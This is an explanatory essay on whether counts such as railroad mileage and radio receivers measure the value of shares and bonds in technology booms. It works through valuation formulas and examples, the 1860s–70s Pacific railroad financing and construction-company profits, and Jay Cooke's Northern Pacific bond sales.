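# Railroad mileage, radio counts and 1920s stock valuations as measures of new technologies

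## What a share is worth, and where a count enters

Investors in a new technology often have little profit to judge it by, so they look at how fast it is spreading. They could look at mileage, the length of line in operation or planned, during the American railroad boom that ended in 1873, and at the number of broadcasting stations and home receivers during the radio boom that ended in 1929. Each of these figures is a count, meaning a number of physical things or users that someone offers as a sign of a company's value. Railroads and radio both spread about as fast as their promoters had said they would, but many investors still lost most of their money.

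Private companies built the railroads, some with grants of public land, and paid for much of the work by selling bonds to American and European investors. Early projects paid well, but according to Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*, railroads then built more lines than demand could support, and returns fell. When stock markets crashed in Vienna in 1873, European investors sold American securities, especially those of railroads. That September Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank that had overextended itself on the Northern Pacific Railway, suspended withdrawals. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the suspension set off the Panic of 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

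Radio had more kinds of builder. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of which new technologies set off speculation, describes how the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programs to sell radio sets, department stores did it to draw in shoppers, and dozens of independent firms opened stations or made receivers. The public bought the shares, often on credit. The Los Angeles Times article *Stock Market Bubble Burst and a Grim Era Began* describes brokers lending at up to 15% interest and big-city banks selling dubious securities to their own depositors. Share prices fell sharply in October 1929. An RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932 (all three prices are for shares as they stood before a five-for-one split in 1929).

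### Bonds, shares and earnings

A bond is a loan to a company, which promises to pay fixed interest every year and, at the end, the sum printed on the bond, its face value. The company owes both whether or not it has earned anything, and failure to pay either is a default. A share of stock is part ownership of the company. Shareholders have a claim on the profit that remains after the company has paid everyone else, and the company may pay them some of it as a dividend.

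Shares in the nineteenth century usually carried a face value too, but it had little to do with their price. In mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company began selling shares with a face value of $100 for $50 each. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that the last of these shares sold for $600 within months.

Earnings per share are a year's profit for common shareholders divided by the number of common shares, and the price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by earnings per share. Financial History (2015) gives an example from August 24, 1921, the low point of the Dow Jones average. Coca-Cola had 500,000 shares at $19 each, so the stock market valued the company at $9.5 million. The dividend yield was 5.26%, or about a dollar a share. The share price was 2.5 times the company's 1923 earnings per share, which puts those earnings at about $7.60. Buyers in 1921 had to guess at that figure,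 and a ratio based on the previous year's profit would have been quite different.

### From a count to a value per share

The usual way to value a company is to forecast the cash it will produce, mark down the later years, and subtract what it owes. McCarthy, Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Valuing Subscription-Based Businesses Using Publicly Disclosed Customer Data*, apply this method to companies that report how many customers they have. They split revenue into the number of customers and the revenue from each. Split the number of customers once more, into an industry total and one company's part of it, and the sum looks like this:

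value per share = [ Σ (N × s × r × m − I) / (1 + k)^t − D ] / S

The sign Σ means "add up over every future year t". The letters stand for these quantities:

- N is the industry count in year t, such as all the miles of railroad in the country.
- s is the company's share of that count.
- r is revenue per unit: what one mile, station or customer brings in during the year.
- m is the profit margin, the part of each dollar of revenue left after running costs and taxes.
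- I is new investment, the money the company must spend that year on building and replacing things.
- k is the return investors require. At 8%, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $46.
- D is the company's debt.
- S is the number of shares.

Strictly, the sum should also include spare assets. For a railroad, these might include unsold land from a land grant, the public land that a government gave for each mile built.

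The same arithmetic explains why one company should have a higher price-earnings ratio than another. If a company pays out a fixed fraction d of its earnings and grows at a steady rate g, its shares are worth d / (k − g) times the coming year's earnings. With k at 9% and a payout of 60%, the ratio is 6.7 for a company that never grows and 15 for one that grows 5% a year.

A made-up railroad shows how a count can affect the value of a share. The country has 50,000 miles of line, and the company owns 2% of them. Each mile brings in $8,000 a year, of which a quarter is profit, and the company spends $400,000 of its yearly profit on renewing track. It owes $10 million and has 100,000 shares. Investors require an 8% return and expect these figures to last forever, so the remaining $1.6 million a year is worth $20 million ($1.6 million divided by 0.08). Subtracting the debt leaves $10 million,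 or $100 a share. The changes in the table are cumulative.

| Change | Company's miles | Revenue per mile | Debt | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | $8,000 | $10 million | $100 |
| Mileage doubles, nationally and for the company | 2,000 | $8,000 | $10 million | $350 |
| The company borrowed to build the new miles | 2,000 | $8,000 | $30 million | $150 |
| Revenue per mile drops by a quarter | 2,000 | $6,000 | $30 million | $25 |

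An investor who looked only at mileage would have seen it double. If the margin then slips from 25% to 23%, the whole business is worth less than its debt. The second row also shows why people get excited about counts. Because the debt and upkeep stay fixed, doubling the mileage more than triples the value of a share, as long as nothing else changes.

### The steps a count leaves out

Railroad mileage or a count of radio sets gives N. The other terms in the formula must come from other sources, and in a young industry some of them may not exist yet.

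A count of units does not show how much revenue each unit will bring in. A mile of track earns nothing until somebody ships freight over it, and two lines between the same towns may split traffic that one could have carried. Sometimes nobody knows what customers will pay for. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that when electric lighting arrived, there was no meter to measure the current. Firms did not know whether to charge by the lamp, by the watt or by subscription, or whether they would make money by selling bulbs or power. An exact count of lamps would not have answered these questions. Radio broadcasting had much the same problem.

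The margin on each subscriber can matter more than the number of subscribers. Damodaran's *User and Subscriber Businesses* compares Netflix, which then had 117.6 million subscribers, with Spotify, which had 71 million. Netflix took in $113 a year from each subscriber and spent 19% of it on serving them, which left about $92. Spotify took in $78 and spent 79%, which left about $16. Damodaran values an existing subscriber at $509 for Netflix and $109 for Spotify. Netflix had about 1.7 times as many subscribers as Spotify, but by these estimates they were worth nearly 8 times as much in total.

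Promoters can reasonably reply that many of a railroad's or a broadcaster's costs stay the same however many people use it, so growth in use can itself raise the margin. The online toy shop eToys made this argument in 2000, when its chief executive said it was losing money on purpose to build the brand. The stock market valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the profitable chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in one day of 1999 as eToys did in the whole year. eToys gained customers, but its costs never fell far enough, and it shut down in March 2001. An argument from scale is a forecast of m, so it needs its own evidence about costs.

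The value of s depends on competition. National Bell's shares went from $50 to $600 after the company settled its patent dispute with the telegraph giant Western Union and the two agreed to stay out of each other's business. The settlement reduced the prospect of competition, which a count of telephones would not have measured. Conversely, when anyone can enter an industry, its count may soar because so many companies are dividing up the business.

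Finally, a share's value depends on the other claims on the company's money. To pay for growth, a company can borrow, which raises its debt D, or issue stock, which raises its number of shares S. Either way, the old shareholders own less of the larger business than the count N suggests. A bondholder can simply check whether each year's profit covers the interest, but N alone isn't enough to determine that either.

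### When a count is informative

A count is a good guide to a share's value when the other terms in the valuation are stable and known. The satellite television company Dish Network is a very favorable case, because its subscribers pay broadly similar monthly fees and it reports how many it gains and loses. McCarthy and colleagues projected its subscribers and revenue from those public figures, used the projections in a full valuation, and got $64.62 a share. The stock closed at $66.38 on the day in May 2015 when Dish published its results. For the satellite radio company Sirius XM, the estimate was $4.24 and the price was $3.90.

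Agreement with the market price shows only that the method reproduces what other investors thought, and they could have been wrong. For Sirius XM, McCarthy and colleagues also swapped in two older methods of projecting customer numbers, kept everything else the same, and got $0.41 and $6.55 a share. Small differences in the forecast count made large differences in value because the company was still growing and most of its costs were fixed. Any company in the middle of a technology boom is in a similar position.

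New units may also be worse than old ones. McCarthy, Skiera and Fader, in *Linking the Value of Customers to Enterprise Value*, imagine a retailer whose total revenue keeps growing while the proportion of new customers who come back within a year falls from 40% to 30%. Revenue from older, more loyal customers hides the decline for a while. The same could happen with railroads. The average mile of track may earn well because the first lines joined the busiest towns, but the next thousand miles may not. Damodaran's rule of thumb is that a sales pitch made up entirely of user numbers, with no operating results, is a dangerous sign.

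### Bubbles and bad bets

People tend to call any sharp rise and fall in prices a bubble, and some historians deliberately define it that way. *The Bubble Triangle*, the first chapter of the history *Boom and Bust*, borrows the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's definition, a long upward movement in price "that then implodes". This makes no claim about causes, which leaves the historian free to look for them. Most economists use a narrower definition. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles*, reviewed 122 papers. Twelve gave no definition, and 92 of the other 110 compared the price with a fundamental value, most often the discounted cash flows that investors expect. By that standard, the price in a bubble is higher than the formula above gives for sensible guesses at each letter. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) also allows for bubbles in which buyers hold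 the price up mainly because they expect to resell to someone else.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise in prices followed by a sharp fall a boom and bust episode. They count it as a bubble only if investors drove up prices and were fooled, and reasonable expectations of future income cannot explain the rise and collapse. If reasonable beliefs justified the high prices, the investors made reasonable bets that turned out poorly. The difference matters for policy, since governments might want to protect people from foolishness but have less reason to stop them from taking considered risks.

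Telling the two apart is hard because a collapse looks the same in both cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that beliefs can be well informed and wrong, or crazy and right, and that somebody can always find a story that makes the price of an uncertain enough venture rational. They therefore use an indirect test, calling an episode a bubble if many novice investors entered during it and identifiable stories about the technology accompanied it. The test is usable, but it is based on who was buying and what they were hearing, and novices can pay a fair price just as professionals can overpay.

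*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2009), presents the most developed case that bets on new technologies can be reasonable. In its model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While the technology operates on a small scale, its failure would hurt few people, so investors don't ask for much extra return. Good news raises prices. Then it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, so its risks affect everyone and investors require a higher return. In the formula, k goes up and the price falls, even though the technology has succeeded. No one in the model expects the fall, which looks predictable afterwards partly because researchers study the technologies that succeeded.

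Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in American railroad stocks before the Civil War, which fell further than other stocks before and during 1857. They date large-scale adoption of railroads to about that year. There were also bank runs in 1857, which Liberty Street Economics blames on failed railroad investments, and the fall in prices fits both accounts. Pástor and Veronesi's railroad data stop in 1861. The mechanism also applies better to shares than to bonds, because a higher k can lower a security's price but doesn't by itself stop a railroad from earning enough to pay its interest.

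Statistical tests have not settled the matter, and they can both detect false bubbles and miss real ones. Standard tests look for explosive growth in prices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, prove that the spread of a major technology can make fundamental value itself grow explosively for a time, so the tests find bubbles too often. Once they removed an estimated technology component from the dot-com years, the remaining explosive growth was concentrated between December 1999 and March 2000. For 1929, the tests may instead have missed a bubble. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market* reports that dividends and share prices moved together over the long run, which under standard tests indicates no bubble. Yet during the same boom the interest rate on loans for buying stock rose unusually far above other short-term rates, and the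 study treats the mismatch as a weakness in the tests.

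## How American railroads were financed and sold by the mile

For the western railroads, the financing laws and some of the sales pamphlets survive. They are better evidence than price tests, which can't show what buyers thought they were buying. Between 1862 and 1873, a railroad with the right charter could receive government loans, public land or permission to borrow for every mile it built. Building track therefore brought in money long before anyone knew whether the line would be profitable.

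### Federal loans and land grants

In July 1862 the U.S. Congress passed *An Act To aid in the construction of a railroad*, known to historians as the Pacific Railroad Act. It chartered the Union Pacific to build west from Nebraska and authorized the Central Pacific to build east from California. For each mile of finished line, the Treasury would issue the company sixteen U.S. government bonds of $1,000 each, paying 6% a year for thirty years. The company could sell these bonds for cash, but when they matured it had to repay the government, including any interest the government had paid in the meantime. The $16,000 a mile was therefore a loan on easy terms, though people often call it a subsidy.

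Congress set higher loan rates for harder ground, which it defined by distance, so the loan for a mile did not depend on what that mile cost to build. The rate was $48,000 a mile for the 150 miles west of the eastern base of the Rocky Mountains and for the 150 miles east of the western base of the Sierra Nevada. It was $32,000 a mile for the stretch between them. The President decided where each mountain range began.

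Construction started slowly, which *History of Public Land Law Development* attributes to weaknesses in the Act, the Civil War and competing demands for capital. One weakness was that the government's loan was a first mortgage, so in a default the Treasury could take the railroad ahead of any private lender. The Treasury also held back 15% to 25% of the bonds until the whole line was finished.

In July 1864 the U.S. Congress dropped the holdback and let companies collect after every 20 miles instead of every 40. In the mountains, a company could now draw up to two-thirds of its loan on graded ground, before it laid any rails. The most valuable change let each company sell its own first-mortgage bonds, up to the amount of the federal loan, and moved the government's claim behind those bonds.

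| Ground | Federal loan per mile | Company's own bonds per mile, at most | Both together | Yearly interest on the company's own bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the line | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 | $960 |
| Between the mountain stretches | $32,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 | $1,920 |
| 300 mountain miles | $48,000 | $48,000 | $96,000 | $2,880 |

Every figure in the table depends on where the mile of track was located. Traffic mattered under the law only later, when the company had to put at least 5% of its net earnings each year toward repaying the federal loan.

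Congress also granted railroads land by the mile. Surveyors divided public land into sections of one square mile, or 640 acres, and the railroads received the odd-numbered sections along their track. The Pacific companies got ten sections for each mile under the 1862 Act and twenty, or 12,800 acres, under the 1864 Act.

Congress chartered the Northern Pacific in 1864 to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. The charter prohibited any payment from the Treasury, and the railroad got no federal loan. Instead it got 12,800 acres of land for each mile of track in states and 25,600 in territories, and it received the land in parcels after government commissioners inspected each 25 miles of finished track. *History of Public Land Law Development* puts the whole grant at about 45 million acres, an area larger than Missouri.

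The government kept the sections in between. It would not sell them for less than $2.50 an acre, but it let homesteaders claim farms there without buying them, so the railroad would have to sell its land next to free land.

### How a construction company made money

This system made building a railroad profitable in itself for anyone who could get hold of the money. Promoters did it by owning the company that built the line. The usual arrangement went roughly like this:

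1. Some of the railroad's directors and large shareholders set up or buy a construction company.
2. As directors of the railroad, they sign a contract with their own construction company at a generous price per mile. Nobody at the table is bargaining for the railroad's other shareholders.
3. As each stretch of track is finished, the railroad collects its federal bonds, issues its own bonds and stock, and passes them on to the builder as payment.
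4. The builder sells the bonds to the public and uses the cash to pay for labor and materials. Whatever remains goes to its owners.
5. The railroad is left with the track and the debt.

Here is a made-up example using the plains rate. A mile costs $25,000 to build, but the contract price is $50,000, which the railroad pays with $32,000 of bonds and $18,000 of its own stock, counted at face value. If the builder sells the bonds at 90 cents on the dollar, it gets $28,800, or $3,800 more than the mile cost. Over 500 miles that comes to $1.9 million in cash, however much traffic the line later carries. The builder's owners also have $9 million of stock at face value, which cost them nothing. Even if the stock turns out to be worthless, they still make a profit, while the railroad owes $32,000 on each mile that cost $25,000.

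The Union Pacific's construction company was Crédit Mobilier, which Liberty Street Economics calls a shell company that the railroad used to inflate costs to maximize government subsidies. Inflated costs fit the scheme above, but they could not increase the government loan, because Congress had fixed the amount per mile. In the mountains, they could at most bring some of the money earlier, because early payments there were limited to two-thirds of the value of the work done.

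Inflated costs also moved money from the railroad to the builder's owners and loosened two limits that Congress had tied to the road's actual cost. The Union Pacific could not issue more stock than that cost, and Congress could cut its fares if net earnings went above 10% of it. Congress had also required buyers of the stock to pay in money. A railroad could obey the letter of that rule by paying its builder in cash, which the builder then used to buy shares.

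Construction profits had some justification. The 1862 terms had attracted little building, and freight revenue from thinly settled country was years away. A profit on construction gave promoters who took a real risk the early payment they wanted. They also ended up with a lot of railroad stock, so those who could not sell it quickly had some reason to want the line to succeed. But the risk doesn't explain why the same people had to be on both sides of the construction contract, and an outside shareholder could not tell a fair reward from an excessive one.

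According to Smithsonian magazine's *How One Robber Baron’s Gamble on Railroads Brought Down His Bank*, railroad owners often made more from construction, land and mineral rights than from running trains. If so, rapid growth in mileage is weaker evidence of demand for transport than it seems, because owners could profit from lines that would never earn enough to cover their interest, as long as investors kept buying the bonds.

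### Jay Cooke and the Northern Pacific bonds

During the Civil War, Jay Cooke's banking house sold more than $1.6 billion of Union bonds, many of them to people of modest means. In 1870 he began financing the Northern Pacific, which had an enormous land grant but no track. That May, Congress let the company pledge land it had not yet earned as security for its bonds. Cooke's firm sold the bonds through local banks around the country, in amounts as small as $100.

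The bonds paid 7.3% a year in gold for thirty years, or two cents a day on $100. Cooke called them "7-30s", a name already familiar because the Treasury had paid the same rate on some of the wartime notes he had sold. His main sales document from around the winter of 1870–71, Northern Pacific Railroad's *The Charter and Amendments*, contains the company's charter and mortgage, followed by a few pages of sales material.

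The case for the bonds in those pages begins with income. Someone who put $1,100 of paper money into U.S. bonds would get about $62 a year in gold, while the same money in Northern Pacific bonds would bring $80.30. Cooke's firm conceded that no investment could be safer than a government bond, but recommended the railroad's bonds "with the same entire confidence". The government was paying off its debts and expected to call in many of its bonds within two years, so their owners would soon need somewhere else to put their savings, and Cooke offered them an income for thirty years.

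The government bonds in this comparison yielded about 5.6% and the railroad's 7.3%. If a defaulted bond had paid nothing, the extra income would have made up for only about a 1.5% chance of default each year. A buyer therefore had to think the risk was no higher than that, although the company had started work only the previous July.

Cooke also advertised in newspapers and on illustrated sheets. Old World Auctions describes one advertisement with a map of the route on the back. Under the slogan "Safe! Profitable! Permanent!", the advertisement compared the railroad's 7.3% return with 5.2% on a U.S. bond.

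#### The land behind each bond

Cooke cited the land as evidence that the bonds were "safe". The pamphlet assured buyers that the trustees, who held the mortgage on the bondholders' behalf, would always control at least 500 acres of average land for every $1,000 of bonds outstanding. The firm cited the Illinois Central, an earlier railroad whose land grant would bring in over $11 an acre, as a guide to the land's value.

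A brochure that Cooke published valued the Northern Pacific's land at between $165 million and $550 million, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. Cooke put the land at 50 million acres at the time, so the range works out to $3.30 to $11 an acre. The top figure matches the Illinois Central's average, but according to the same history, the Northern Pacific's route ran almost entirely through virgin territory, with no important development along it.

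The mortgage set the amount of bonds at $50,000 a mile, which makes it possible to check the promise of 500 acres. A mile in a territory earned 25,600 acres, or 512 for each $1,000 bond, but a mile in a state earned only half that. The historians' figures for the whole railroad, 45 million acres and 2,128 miles, give about 420 acres a bond. What those acres would do for a bondholder depended almost entirely on their price:

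- At $2.50 an acre, the lowest price the mortgage allowed during construction, they would bring in about $1,060. That would repay the bond and leave almost nothing for interest.
- At about $7.50 an acre, they would cover the bond and all thirty years of interest.
- At the Illinois Central's $11, they would bring in about $4,650, and the bond would look very safe.

Cooke's firm listed 60 million acres of land in the mortgage and 50 million in the later brochure. The modern estimate is 45 million.

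A more basic problem was that the company could get the land only by building the railroad, and it had to sell bonds to build it. The land would be worth $11 an acre only if the railroad brought settlers and they prospered. People in the region had already seen land prices fall when a hoped-for railroad didn't come. At Superior, Wisconsin, in the 1850s, town lots once priced at $2,000 could not be sold after promoters failed to win a land grant for a line to the city and the Panic of 1857 hit. The Northern Pacific's land eventually paid for much of its construction, but that took many years, and interest on the bonds was due from the start.

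#### Route, climate and future traffic

Cooke's pamphlet listed five kinds of business for the railroad:

- government mail, troops and supplies
- the trade of people already living along the route
- the trade of British settlements to the north
- a share of the traffic between the Atlantic and the Pacific
- the trade of the "millions of people who will soon occupy the magnificent country"

The first three existed to some degree. The fourth depended on winning traffic from a rival line that was already running, and the fifth depended on people who had not yet moved there. The list contains no estimates of tonnage, fares or running costs, so Cooke gave buyers a route and a population forecast but not the revenue per mile or profit margin used in the valuation formula.

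Cooke's firm also had to persuade people that the northern plains were not frozen. *Rare Early Promotional Map for the Northern Pacific Railroad*, a map dealer's description, explains that the promotional maps carried lines of equal temperature, meant to show that the route ran through a mild climate. It quotes the 1871 brochure on a climate "warm enough to ripen crops". Another promotional text from that year, quoted by Buckingham Books, likened the weather to that of central New York "without its dampness and chill". The pamphlet also had a separate German edition, and *German Promotional Pamphlet Promoting Investment in the Northern Pacific* translates one of its headings as "The American Germany". Construction crews, however, had engines sink into mud or slide off the tracks at 36 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, according to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on the historian M. John Lubetkin.

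#### What the mortgage allowed

Readers could have learned a good deal about the risks from the mortgage, which was in the same pamphlet. During construction, the company would pay interest from the road's earnings and from selling more bonds. Bondholders therefore could not tell from on-time payments whether the railroad was earning money, because part of each payment could come from later bond buyers.

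Cooke's position was also awkward. His firm sold the bonds and held the proceeds on deposit until the company needed them. He and J. Edgar Thomson, president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, were also the two trustees responsible for protecting the bondholders. If the company defaulted, the trustees were obliged to act only if holders of at least $10 million of bonds jointly requested it. That amounted to 100,000 of the smallest bonds, whose owners were scattered around the country and mostly strangers to each other.

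The Northern Pacific's bonds came to $50,000 a mile, which at 7.3% cost $3,650 a year in interest. That was more than the Union Pacific or Central Pacific owed each year on its own bonds, leaving aside the federal loan, for a mile of mountain track, even though most of the Northern Pacific's first stretch crossed Minnesota rather than mountains. If a quarter of revenue was left after running costs, each mile had to bring in $14,600 a year to pay the interest.

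### Earnings per mile in print

An investor could check whether $14,600 was plausible by looking at railroads that were already running. Henry Varnum Poor, who had edited the *American Railroad Journal*, began publishing an annual *Manual of the Railroads of the United States* in 1868. It tabulated mileage, stocks and bonds, and earnings company by company. A reader could use it to compare a railroad's capitalization per mile (its stocks and bonds at face value divided by its miles of line) with its earnings per mile.

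Suppose two railroads each have 500 miles of line and earn $1,800 a mile after running costs. The first was built by an insiders' construction company on the terms in the example above, so it has $32,000 of bonds and $18,000 of stock for each mile. If all the bonds pay 6%, it owes $1,920 a mile in interest, $120 more than it earns. The second was built more cheaply and has $15,000 of bonds and $15,000 of stock a mile. It pays $900 a mile in interest and has $900 left for shareholders, a return of 6% on the face value of their stock. Comparing the railroads' mileage, or even their earnings per mile, would not reveal this difference in capitalization.

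Congress lent to the Pacific companies by the mile, but it also wanted to know about their earnings. The 1862 Act required them to file a sworn statement with the Treasury every year, giving their receipts from passengers and from freight, their expenses and their debts.

Better measures than mileage were available, but they had serious limits. Railroads supplied their own figures, and an inflated construction contract would go into the books as the cost of the road. The capitalization figures were face values rather than market prices. Most importantly, a railroad still under construction had no earnings. An investor considering the Northern Pacific could only look up other railroads and guess which of them it would come to resemble. Cooke's firm had made this kind of comparison with the Illinois Central's land, but not with any railroad's earnings.

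Bond sellers also used Poor's reputation. In 1872 Caleb Wetmore invoked "the author of Poor's Railroad Manual" in *The first mortgage seven-thirty gold bonds of the Northern Pacific Railroad Co*, a 48-page pamphlet with tables. Its subtitle, on the route, resources, progress and business of the road, is worded nearly the same as Cooke's. A small-town buyer of a $100 bond was probably more likely to see Poor's name in a pamphlet like this than to consult the *Manual* itself.

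### Did investors value railroads by their mileage?

Popular accounts of later booms sometimes claim that railroad investors valued companies simply by their miles of track. The claim has some basis, because mileage determined how much a company could borrow from the government, how much land it received and how many bonds it could issue.

The people who bought the securities were not necessarily paying for mileage. The arguments in Cooke's pamphlet concern interest, land, the national charter, the route and future trade. Its prominent figures in miles are mostly for distance saved. According to the pamphlet, the line would be at least 500 miles shorter than the existing one between Lake Michigan and San Francisco, and would bring New York 1,400 miles nearer to the ports of China and Japan. If buyers had been valuing railroads by length, a shorter route would have been an odd selling point.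 The title of the Northern Pacific Railroad's 1873 pamphlet, *The Northern Pacific Railroad*, also lists "its land grant, resources, traffic and tributary country".

Mileage had one legitimate use in the campaign: it showed bond buyers how construction was going. The pamphlet reported that crews were at work on the 233 miles between Lake Superior and the Red River and would finish around the following August. Finished miles showed that the project was real, and each 25 of them brought more land under the mortgage. But bondholders also needed to know about traffic, which mileage didn't measure.

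Sales literature shows what the seller thought would persuade people, not necessarily what did. Cooke had years of experience selling to this public, so his judgment deserves some weight. But the campaign fell short of its goal, and many people who saw the offer did not buy. *New 7-30 Gold Load of the Northern Pacific Railroad Co*, by the print dealer The Old Print Shop, puts sales at about $30 million by the end of 1871, too little to finish the line. If that figure is right, it was enough for 600 miles at the mortgage rate.

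Richard White, a historian of the transcontinental railroads, attributes the bond sales mainly to Cooke's reputation. He told Smithsonian magazine that the buyers were "living off of the promises of famous people they had trusted before", and compared them to buyers of cryptocurrency. His 2003 article in *The Journal of American History*, *Information, Markets, and Corruption*, reports that the bondholders felt betrayed after Cooke's bank failed. The *New York Sun* described them as "the intelligent classes, who read newspapers", people with constant access to information.

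The evidence for this is better than the evidence for the claim about mileage, but it has gaps. The comparison with cryptocurrency is a modern historian's judgment, and the *Sun* was describing the buyers after they had lost their money, so neither is a bondholder's own explanation from the time of purchase. But trust fits the other facts well. The pamphlet relied openly on Cooke's record with government bonds, and a buyer in Philadelphia could not check the soil of Dakota or the weather in Montana. Newspapers would not have helped the buyer much if they were carrying Cooke's advertisements.

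The *Sun*'s description also makes it hard to blame the losses on ignorance. Some people in the business looked at where the railroads went and saw trouble coming. In December 1872 the banker James Lees complained in a letter about capital wasted on "railroads through deserts—beginning nowhere and ending nowhere".

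## Why more miles did not bring railroad investors more income

Railroads kept building after James Lees complained about lines through deserts in December 1872, but the average mile brought in less money every year until 1879. The national totals, nearly all from Poor's *Manual*, appear in the Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Abstract of the United States* for 1889, with a note that no comprehensive earnings figures exist from before 1871.

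In the table, revenue is everything customers paid, and net earnings are what remained after running costs but before interest and dividends. Some companies did not report earnings, so the per-mile figures use only the mileage of those that did. Cain gives yearly totals for that mileage in *Road mileage operated by railroads*.

| Year | Miles in operation, end of year | Miles run by companies reporting earnings | Revenue per mile | Net earnings per mile | Dividends, all companies |
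|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 39,250 | – | – | – | – |
| 1868 | 42,229 | – | – | – | – |
| 1869 | 46,844 | – | – | – | – |
| 1870 | 52,914 | – | – | – | – |
| 1871 | 60,293 | 44,614 | $9,040 | $3,180 | $56.5 million |
| 1872 | 66,171 | 57,323 | $8,120 | $2,890 | $64.4 million |
| 1873 | 70,268 | 66,237 | $7,950 | $2,780 | $67.1 million |
| 1874 | 72,385 | 69,273 | $7,510 | $2,740 | $67.0 million |
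| 1875 | 74,096 | 71,759 | $7,010 | $2,590 | $74.3 million |
| 1876 | 76,808 | 73,508 | $6,760 | $2,540 | $68.0 million |
| 1877 | 79,088 | 74,112 | $6,380 | $2,310 | $58.6 million |
| 1878 | 81,767 | 78,960 | $6,210 | $2,380 | $53.6 million |
| 1879 | 86,584 | 82,223 | $6,430 | $2,670 | $61.7 million |

For 1879 the table uses the Bureau's mileage for the reporting companies. Using Cain's figure of 79,009 miles instead would give revenue of about $6,700 a mile.

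The drop between 1871 and 1873 is hard to interpret because the reporting companies ran 74% of the country's mileage in 1871 and 94% in 1873, and the newcomers to the *Manual* may have been weaker railroads. Coverage hardly changed after 1873, so the later decline is better evidence. Between 1873 and 1878 the reporting companies' mileage grew by 19% and their revenue fell by 7%. Net earnings rose by 2%, partly because companies cut costs, including wages, but dividends fell by a fifth.

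Meanwhile the face value of the companies' stocks and bonds rose by 21%, to about $4.6 billion. Net earnings in 1878 came to 4.1% of that. Many of the bonds promised 6% or 7%, so the industry could pay its bondholders in full only if shareholders got very little. Prices in general were also falling, so a dollar of revenue bought more in 1878 than in 1873, but this didn't help companies pay their interest, which was fixed in dollars.

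Counts of the miles built during the boom differ. Poor counted 31,018 new miles from 1868 to 1873, with a peak of 7,379 in 1871. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has the same peak in its series *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. The Census Office's *Statistics of Railroads*, which used construction histories collected from the companies for the 1880 census, has a peak of about 7,440 miles in 1872, a year for which Poor counted fewer than 5,900. In both counts, construction fell to 1,600 or 1,700 miles in 1875.

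### Doubling the mileage of one railroad

Suppose a 100-mile railroad takes in $10,000 a mile each year and keeps 35% of that after running costs, about the national average in 1873. It owes 7% interest on $30,000 of bonds for each mile. It then builds another 100 miles on the same terms, but through an area with less traffic, where it takes in only $3,000 a mile.

| | Old line | New line | Whole railroad |
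|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Net earnings (35%) | $350,000 | $105,000 | $455,000 |
| Interest | $210,000 | $210,000 | $420,000 |
| Left for shareholders | $140,000 | –$105,000 | $35,000 |

Mileage has doubled, and revenue and net earnings are both up by 30%. An investor who checked earnings instead of mileage would still have seen growth. But shareholders' income has fallen by three-quarters, because interest doubled along with mileage. A new mile has to bring in $6,000 a year to cover its own interest of $2,100.

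Bondholders are worse off as well. Before the extension, the company could have lost 40% of its revenue and still paid its interest. Afterwards, a fall of 8% would leave it short of money for interest, even if it cut its running costs in proportion. The average American railroad's revenue per mile fell by 22% between 1873 and 1878.

The best argument for the extension is that a new line brings traffic to the old one, though this applies only to a company that already has a busy main line. When wheat starts its trip on a branch, the railroad earns revenue on both the branch and the main line. If the extra traffic raised the old line's revenue from $10,000 to $13,000 a mile, shareholders' income would return to $140,000. Some branches probably did raise income in this way, but the Northern Pacific did not have a busy main line.

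### Thin traffic, rate wars and fixed interest

The Northern Pacific built well ahead of settlement. The 1870 census counted about 14,000 people in Dakota Territory, leaving out most of the Native people who lived there. By Poor's count, the United States had one mile of railroad for every 723 people at the start of 1871, a ratio that would have given the territory about 20 miles. By June 1873 the company had laid nearly 200 miles of track across the territory, from Fargo to Bismarck. It did not run regular trains there in the first winters.

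There was plenty of traffic between Chicago and the Atlantic, but too many railroads competed for it. The New York Central, the Erie and the Pennsylvania, each with connecting lines, were already carrying it when the Baltimore and Ohio reached Chicago in 1874. A railroad owes interest and must maintain its track whether its trains are full or empty. A manager with a rival nearby would therefore take freight at almost any rate that covered the cost of one more train, and the rival would match that rate.

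The New York Central collected 1.57 cents for carrying a ton one mile in 1873, 1.05 cents in 1876 and 0.91 cents in 1878. The Michigan Central's rate fell from 1.89 cents to 0.85 cents between 1873 and 1878. Shippers responded by sending more, and FRED's *Freight Ton-Miles, Thirteen Railroads for United States* shows traffic on thirteen railroads growing by 17% from 1873 to 1876. At the New York Central's rates, though, traffic would have had to grow by half over those three years to keep freight revenue level. Rates fell partly because of rivalry, but also because steel rails and heavier engines were making transport cheaper and most other prices were falling.

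The Union Pacific's construction costs included its promoters' profits. The economist Robert Fogel, in a 1960 book on the company, estimated those profits at $13 million to $16.5 million, or very roughly $12,000 to $16,000 a mile. If the railroad had borrowed that money at 6%, it would have needed an extra $2,100 to $2,700 of revenue per mile each year, at a 35% margin, just to pay the interest. The line's higher cost gave shippers in Nebraska no reason to pay more.

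The financier Jay Gould's Wabash line, in the Midwest, later also had trouble with fixed interest. In 1884 Gould's side asked a court to take charge of the railroad before it had missed a payment. Gould kept control when the Wabash reorganized in 1889, but holders of first-mortgage bonds that paid 7% on average had to accept new ones that paid 5%. That cut the income on a $1,000 bond from $70 a year to $50.

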